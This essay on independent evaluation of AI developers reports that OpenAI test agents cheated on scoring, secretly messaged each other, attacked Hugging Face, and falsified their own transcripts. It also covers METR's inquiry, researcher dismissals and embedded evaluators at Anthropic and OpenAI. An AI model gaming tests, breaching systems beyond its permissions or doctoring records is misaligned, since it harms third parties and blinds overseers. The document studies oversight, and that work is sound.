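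Epoch could publish a bad result without anyone's approval, which gave it more freedom over scoring than most private testers have before a release. It gave up control over the problems and over when it could name OpenAI as its sponsor. Epoch could probably have secured the right to name OpenAI from the start if it had insisted before signing, because OpenAI would have lost very little by agreeing and wanted a benchmark that people would believe.

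## The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Epoch needed OpenAI's money for FrontierMath, while METR needed OpenAI's records, and employees who could explain them, to find out how OpenAI's agents had come to break into Hugging Face. About five weeks after METR published its report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the employee who had been METR's main technical contact. He says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

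In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test would be scored.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood Research had the narrower job of examining how the agents had behaved.

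### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked as a METR contractor, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, one day after publishing a proposal for investigations of this kind. The plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice, for two days each time. METR published the report on 26 August.

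The extra visits changed the findings. During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete this set was by taking 100 random messages sent by agents and trying to trace each one to its sender. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. When OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, it estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

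METR described this gap in its draft. OpenAI responded by providing about 1,200 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search similar to one METR had proposed. METR already had some of them. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to an agent in the set.

They learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all in small tests of the technique. A two-day investigation would have missed it, though METR's first draft warned that the evidence was too incomplete for confident conclusions. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the missing records, but no published obligation required it to, and a less cooperative company could have let METR publish without them.

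The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data. Several went beyond the records and told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period under investigation began. OpenAI also disclosed this in a talk at the security conference Black Hat.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. This access is less of a worry than the free tokens METR uses in its other research, because the investigation used it up and METR would not miss it afterwards.

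### What the investigation left out

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded two topics that METR had proposed, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

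Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) challenged these limits in a 9 September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only a single week. METR's account largely supports him on the transcripts, although the agreed period was longer than a week and OpenAI expanded the data when METR asked. Blumenthal added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether METR and Redwood had received any data about that site.

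If the posts are what they appear to be, METR's report could be accurate about one week in July and still lead readers to underestimate the problem. The British academics who did research for government departments had a similar difficulty when officials set the questions at the start.

Even within the agreed dates, much remained unclear to METR. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, but METR could not question it because OpenAI had deactivated it, and the company said its own researchers could not use it either. METR also had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems directly. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, but they relied partly on the company's word for this. They also could not rule out that some agents had altered records without leaving a trace.

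Another limitation was METR's reliance on an OpenAI model to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not have read so much in six days, so METR had little choice but to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The UN Evaluation Group's conflict-of-interest rule would keep a person with a comparable history off the team.

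OpenAI and METR agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. The public report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is roughly the disclosure that Tern should have asked for in its hypothetical contract with Halden, although METR doesn't say how many cuts OpenAI made.

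More troublingly, METR acknowledges in a footnote that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This awareness affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and its motive was partly public-spirited, since a developer that regrets one investigation may refuse the next. But as with METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, readers cannot check how much this concern changed the text.

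### The dismissals

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's response to the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

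Each of them gives a different account of the reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. He says he received no details and nothing in writing. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, quotes his reply that "Talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any.
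- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They write that nobody had run an investigation like the Hugging Face one before and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". They say that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood, and that Balesni kept his managers informed of his work with other companies and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also deny being the source of a press report about the design of OpenAI's newest models.

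The letter asks OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. It also asks the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Its writers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict what evaluators could see.

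OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

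### What is disputed and what OpenAI has not disclosed

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether breaking them was the real reason for the dismissals. Both could be partly right about the rules, because OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but no clear policy on what employees could tell investigators it had invited in.

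OpenAI's public statements leave it unclear how much the dismissals had to do with METR. Forlini reported that the company did not link them to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told reporters that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that some of the alleged mishandling did concern that work, which fits what Korbak says he was told, but it is weak evidence because NPR was paraphrasing. Wang's account of her own dismissal doesn't involve METR.

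In these statements OpenAI did not identify the policies, the information or the people who received it. METR declined to comment to NPR. Employers often have good reasons to keep disciplinary cases private, and publishing details of a leak could make it worse, but how this case should be judged depends on those details. If Korbak gave METR secrets about an unreleased model that had nothing to do with the investigation, many employers would have dismissed him. If he explained how OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts, he was giving METR the help it sought for the investigation.

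No public evidence shows that OpenAI was punishing anyone for METR's findings. OpenAI had already published its own report alongside METR's, and in November it brought more outside evaluators into the company. These steps suggest that it was not turning away from outside evaluators altogether, but they offer less reassurance that employees will speak freely to them.

### Protecting the people who inform evaluators

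Evaluators depend on insiders. In the invented reading programme, the publisher's manual shows what the lessons should contain, but a teacher can tell the evaluator that everyone skips the last twenty minutes. The evaluator would normally talk to her without the head teacher in the room and write that "several teachers" shorten the lessons.

The professional codes support this practice. The UN Evaluation Group requires evaluators to respect people's right to give information in confidence and to make sure that nobody can trace sensitive information to its source. The AEA expects evaluators to follow accepted rules on consent, confidentiality and preventing harm to participants. But these duties bind the evaluator, who cannot stop the district from dismissing the teacher. The development banks go further by giving their evaluators a right to speak to staff, but their rule that nobody should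 suffer for a judgement protects the evaluation staff, not the loan officer who told them where a project went wrong.

Anonymity also protects sources poorly inside an AI company. METR attributes one explanation of the agents' teamwork to "one researcher". OpenAI had arranged access to its researchers, so it could presumably narrow the source to nine people, and perhaps to the one or two who knew about that part of the training. Korbak could not have been anonymous, since OpenAI had made him the contact.

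An insider at a developer also has more to keep secret than a teacher does. Suppose a Halden engineer is explaining to Tern how she selected some transcripts, and mentions that the same model did something worse in May, before the agreed period starts in June. Tern would regard this as an honest answer that stops it from misreading the data, while Halden's lawyers might regard it as an unauthorised disclosure. If she expects to be judged by the lawyers' standard, she will answer only the question she was asked, and Tern will not know that she left anything out.

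The case for strict rules is that evaluators work with competing companies. METR now has people inside Anthropic, so OpenAI has a real interest in what its employees tell METR, even if it can remove secrets from the published report. A developer could also reasonably refuse to grant complete immunity for anything said to an evaluator, because that would protect an employee who used the interviews to pass on trade secrets.

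It could still agree to written rules before the first interview. These might let employees answer any question within the evaluation's subject, including questions about earlier events that affect how to interpret the evidence. A named person could settle doubtful cases the same day, and employees could not later be disciplined for following that person's advice. OpenAI's later arrangements with outside teams include rules on speaking with employees, and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter has a clause on retaliation.

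Disciplinary cases are harder, because the managers under evaluation may also decide whether an informant broke the rules. A board committee could review any dismissal that involved contact with an evaluator, hear the evaluator's account in confidence, and require written reasons. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an obvious candidate, although its independence would matter a great deal. Blumenthal had already asked when the committee learned of the break-ins and what role it had in the work with outside investigators.

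In October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The term doesn't quite fit Korbak, because whistleblowers usually go around their employer to report wrongdoing, and Korbak says he was doing work his employer had assigned him. A policy that protects only people who report wrongdoing could therefore leave out the employees an evaluator talks to most.

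Evaluators can report, without the developer's help, how many employees they asked to interview, how many declined and whether a manager was present. If nine researchers speak at length in one investigation and only two agree to do so in the next, readers should at least ask why.

### The eight questions

| Question | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | OpenAI, by agreement with METR, which took on a Redwood researcher as a contractor |
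| Who pays? | No fee; OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use |
| Who sets the questions? | OpenAI set the dates and added one question; the other six resembled METR's own |
| What access and time does the evaluator get? | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but no use of the main model and no direct search of OpenAI's systems |
| Who controls publication? | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
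| Who receives the findings and must respond? | OpenAI's staff, then the public; OpenAI published its own report but had no stated duty to answer METR's |
| What other ties exist? | METR also tests OpenAI's models before release and needs its cooperation for future work |
| What protects the evaluator after an unwelcome finding? | METR's donors and its work with other developers; METR's account of the terms mentions no protection for employees who helped |

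METR got much deeper access in this investigation than in its pre-release tests, and it got most of that access by telling OpenAI exactly what was missing. It could press for more because OpenAI was only one of its several sources of work. An OpenAI researcher deciding how fully to answer METR's questions is in a weaker position, because OpenAI is their only employer.

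## METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask the company for every batch of records. In September 2026, a few weeks after they published their findings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much more permanent arrangement. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* urged the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Because companies that promise to slow down need a way to show that they have, Amodei wanted each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

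Amodei added that the idea had a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and rejects the comparison completely, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

### What a bank supervisor can do

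An embedded evaluator's daily work may resemble a bank examiner's. Both work in another organization's offices, read its internal records and question its employees while managers are still deciding what to do. But an American bank examiner also has legal authority. She can demand the bank's records, and the bank can't make her leave. Her agency can order the bank to stop a risky practice, fine it or remove its executives. If METR found a dangerous practice at Anthropic, it could tell the managers and warn the public, but it could not force the company to stop.

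Payment affects independence less than one might expect. U.S. national banks pay the fees that fund their main federal supervisor, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank gains nothing by threatening to withhold them.

METR has a stronger position than American bank supervisors in one respect, because it is at Anthropic largely to publish, while they keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential. But supervisors can force a bank to change without the public hearing about it, whereas Anthropic may not be forced to fix a danger even after METR makes it public.

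Gyges accuses Amodei of a malicious lie, which goes too far. Amodei compared METR's placement inside Anthropic to that of supervisors inside banks, but he did not claim that METR would have their powers. A month earlier he had endorsed a central AI regulator similar to FINRA, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under a government agency and can fine or expel them. So he does not seem to have wanted METR to replace a regulator. Still, someone who read only the essay could easily think that METR had a supervisor's authority.

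### METR's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic has given the six-person team company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The team can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analyses, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). METR may publish its conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information, according to Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026).

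These terms are a clear improvement on the veto Anthropic still held over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published five days after the announcement. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented, but kept their conclusions. They expected different terms to govern METR's future work.

It is less clear how narrow the exceptions will be in practice. For two reports METR published in November, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a company with this right can remove most of the evidence without vetoing a report. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, so readers would at least know which conclusions to treat with more caution.

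METR took no payment from Anthropic for the larger of the two November reports, though it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Donors pay METR's staff. Using Anthropic's equipment also improves security, because Anthropic's secrets need not pass through METR's own systems. That matters because METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an employer can usually see what people do on its computers. Anthropic could reassure METR by agreeing not to monitor which files the team opens, except to investigate a suspected leak.

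Either side could end the arrangement. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and unlike a supervisor, it has no statutory right to stay if the company withdraws the invitation. METR could also afford to leave, since it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August. Expelling METR would attract attention, so a company that wanted less scrutiny might prefer to refuse more of METR's requests. An agreement could address both possibilities by requiring whichever side ends the work to give public reasons, and by letting METR publish a yearly count of the requests Anthropic refused, as the development banks' standards recommend.

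### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic had announced its other embedded evaluator, Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as the lead. Faculty will test and attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and try to break their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such evaluations. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the combined figure.

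An investment of $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its best-funded half-year. But "expect to invest" is a weaker commitment than a contract, and building capacity could mean training Accenture's staff, buying computing power or writing tests. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much Accenture will receive from the company it is judging. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

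Accenture stands to gain much more from Anthropic's success than from any evaluation fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Anthropic's model Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture now advertises a "bench of Claude experts" to its clients and sells Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic. If Faculty reported that Claude's safeguards were easy to defeat, Accenture would have to explain that finding to customers it had recently persuaded to buy Claude.

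To see how this could outweigh a fee, suppose, with invented numbers, that a consulting firm makes $300 million a year in profit from work based on one developer's model, and that a harsh report makes the developer 10 percentage points more likely to send that work to a rival. The firm's expected loss is $30 million a year, even if the developer pays for the evaluation in full and never mentions the report. This loss could affect the evaluation even if the evaluators are honest, because their managers might assign fewer people to the tests most likely to cause trouble.

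Accenture would not qualify under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which rules out other significant business between an embedded evaluator and the developer. Similarly, American accounting firms may not audit a company with which they have a close business relationship, such as selling a product together. Anthropic's own criteria, published in October, are looser: evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet the test of financial independence because it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic. Operational independence is harder for a firm with a whole practice built around Claude.

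Accenture still has some advantages over METR. It can hire at a scale that METR can't, and it knows how companies use the models they buy. A consultant who has installed AI agents with access to payroll systems, for example, may think to test whether they pay the wrong people, which a researcher worried about human extinction may overlook. Accenture also has some commercial reason to find faults early, since its clients will be angry if they find them first. This incentive is strongest for everyday failures that clients would notice and weak for rare or hidden dangers, which are the main reason to have evaluators inside a developer.

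The safeguards were far from complete when Anthropic announced the partnership. The company said that many details were unsettled and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It also stressed that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. The World Bank's evaluation office decides its own staff's pay and promotions, which suggests where to begin. Faculty's testers would be better protected if nobody who earns money from selling Claude could decide their pay or promotions, and if they could publish without those people's permission.

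### What METR found about Anthropic's research

METR's first substantial findings from inside Anthropic concerned what Amodei had warned about. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks over eleven weeks. METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training computing power, staffing and AI use.

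Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

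When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more experiments. Another thought hiring was the biggest factor.

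In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the effect on the company as a whole could be much smaller. If an experiment takes ten days to prepare and ten days to run, preparing it twelve times faster cuts the total from 20 days to about 11. The researcher then finishes experiments less than twice as fast, and some of them will teach her nothing.

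METR did not use the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not be a good guide to messier work. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

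AP (2026) omitted some of this caution from its opening sentence, which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier but did not limit the claim to well-specified tasks.

### Whether METR was candid

A finding that Anthropic is improving its models quickly is a poor test of candour, because Amodei had already said so and customers and investors might be pleased to hear it. METR's comments on what Anthropic had told the public are a better test.

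According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI in its public risk report in August but put it at less than double. METR could also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of a factor of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

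Nothing in the public version was false, but an outside tester could not have seen from it how close to the line Anthropic's own estimate was. METR could, because it had both documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it was not merely flattering the company, because it also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

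METR had published unwelcome findings about Anthropic before its staff began working inside the company. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to update the public version. It is unclear whether METR will be as willing to publish bad news after its staff have spent two years inside Anthropic.

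Readers will find that hard to judge if Anthropic keeps redacting most of the best evidence, as it did in the November assessment. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

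Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa, citing AP, reports that McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument is reasonable on this subject, because publishing a precise account of what speeds up AI research would help every competitor and work against slowing the industry down.

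But the same argument would justify redacting the best evidence every time METR studies how fast Anthropic is moving, which is what Amodei wanted evaluators to verify. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody can repeat an analysis without the data, but Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the full version in confidence and publish a short opinion on whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions. The Joint Committee's standards encourage this kind of outside check, and a government institute such as UK AISI could do it without revealing anything to a competitor.

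### Friends, funders and former colleagues

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges gives METR credit for candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. He argues that an accountant who was as close to the people she audited would probably have to step aside, and that her managers might have to as well. He wants METR to hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the results.

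Gyges also traces financial links between METR and Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, which is also Epoch's largest donor, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving once funded the centre from which METR emerged. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits that he can't prove it.

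The funding connection is the weaker of these complaints. If the RAND grant is part of the $71 million that METR raised this year, it makes up about a seventh of the total, and a funder would have to influence RAND before it could influence METR. The social ties are more direct. A METR researcher who writes that a safeguard failed may be criticising someone she sees socially, and she could soften the criticism for that reason even if she doesn't want a job or a grant from Anthropic.

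Others criticize METR from the opposite direction. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

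METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to judging models. The timing of Christiano's appointment does not rule out a conflict of interest, because an investigator's spouse might know of a coming appointment, or hope for one, during the investigation. There is no public evidence that this happened here, but the development banks' rules cover close relatives because an outsider could never check whether it had.

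The two kinds of criticism imply different errors. METR's staff may exaggerate the dangers of AI if they are alarmed about it, or play them down if they are fond of Anthropic's staff. These errors won't neatly cancel out. Evaluators and developers who share a view of the future may agree on which dangers deserve attention and neglect the rest. They could spend months on whether a model might escape human control and hardly look at whether it gives bad medical advice. Accenture is useful here because few people would think a consulting firm belongs to a movement.

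METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges doubts that METR could even record what the company is doing. He is right if METR's job is to watch everything. But six people can check a few important claims each year if they choose the claims themselves, just as an evaluator can assess a reading programme without sitting in every classroom. Covering the whole industry would be harder. METR lists five developers with which it has run pilot assessments, and a team of six at each would occupy 30 of its roughly 35 employees, a total that includes administrative staff.

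### How each side depends on the other's reputation

METR's influence now depends partly on being the organisation that has inside access to Anthropic. Senators, journalists and donors listen to it because it knows things they can't find out. If METR lost its access over a harsh report, it would also lose some of that influence, even if its income didn't fall.

Anthropic also depends on METR. Its chief executive said publicly that embedded evaluators would make the company's commitments verifiable, and gave METR as the example. If METR quit and explained why, Anthropic would struggle to persuade anyone that the next evaluator was independent. This gives METR some power, which is greatest while few other organisations could credibly replace it. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Adding evaluators makes it less likely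 that all of them will miss the same fault, but it also makes each one easier to replace and so reduces its power.

Mutual dependence can also give both sides a reason to keep quiet. Suppose that Tern, the invented tester, has worked inside Halden for a year and has twice reported that the company's monitoring catches misbehaving agents. Tern then discovers that the monitoring has not covered one class of agents since before Tern arrived. The discovery would embarrass both Halden and Tern, whose two reports were wrong. Halden's managers suggest describing the problem as a recent configuration error. Tern's staff have no financial reason to agree, but agreeing would spare them embarrassment too.

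A short test before release rarely creates this temptation, because the tester has little history with the company to defend. Rotating staff would help. On paper, auditors in Gujarat could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. METR could replace a third of its team each year and have the newcomers recheck an old conclusion before starting new work. They would need time to learn how Anthropic works, but would have less reason to protect what their predecessors wrote.

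### The eight questions

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR's donors; Anthropic provides free tokens, equipment and workspace | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| Who sets the questions? | METR controlled its methods and conclusions in the November assessment | The partnership covers model testing, alignment and safeguards; many details were unsettled in September |
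| What access and time does the evaluator get? | Six people with continuing access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team; in the November assessment, Anthropic could decline requests | Continuing access comparable to an employee's, as planned in September |
| Who controls publication? | METR publishes without a veto; Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose them | No standard yet for how embedded evaluators report |
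| Who receives the findings and must respond? | Anthropic and the public; no outside authority compels a response | Anthropic first; no outside authority compels a response |
| What other ties exist? | Friendships, shared offices, a former Anthropic employee, and indirect links to Anthropic's investors | A joint business group, about 30,000 staff for training on Claude, and a joint security product |
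| What protects the evaluator after an unwelcome finding? | Donors' commitments and the publicity that expulsion would bring | Its size and its many other clients, though it could lose business built on Claude |

The main threat to METR's independence is friendship, while Accenture's is money, so a finding they both reached would be more convincing than one from either alone, provided they worked separately. Anthropic could ask both to test the same safeguard once a year without seeing each other's drafts, and let both publish what they find.

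## Four outside teams inside OpenAI

Sam Altman's promise of 12 September gave evaluators reason to expect terms at OpenAI much like those METR later received at Anthropic. Two months later, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four will see more of OpenAI than testers normally see before a release. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

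An ordinary OpenAI researcher who notices an odd result can message the colleague who ran the experiment, search old discussions for an explanation and open the related files, all in one afternoon. An assessor in the pilots can do some of this within an agreed subject, but has to ask OpenAI for the rest.

Apollo Research had argued in September that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model miss too much. A model may do its worst damage inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its own uses of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo added that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than the final version, so no test of that version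 could have caught it.

### What each team is there to examine

All four pilots cover training and internal use, so OpenAI has at least accepted Apollo's point about where testers should look. Apollo will ask whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It plans to assess four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

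METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run. This is a gain for METR, because its July agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the agents' behaviour arose in training. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

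Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The Joint Committee's standards encourage this kind of metaevaluation. If the tests turn out to be weak, readers will have reason to doubt the reassuring results in several system cards.

Goodfire will study models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, which makes its pilot a different kind of work from the other three.

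### Time, money and the choice of staff

Apollo planned to send six people for four months. If they all work full-time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with roughly 28 for METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic. Transluce has six weeks from early December, with the holidays in the middle.

Neither pilot is continuous. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the research institute GovAI published nine days after Altman's promise, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo's two planned reports in four months would meet that pace while the pilot lasted. But the end of a pilot is a natural time for the developer to reconsider the arrangement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. OpenAI may well know what Transluce found before deciding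 how much access to give it next time, so Transluce could lose access by annoying OpenAI, even though it takes no fee.

OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, but METR and Transluce are working without fees, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Apollo generally asks for a market fee.

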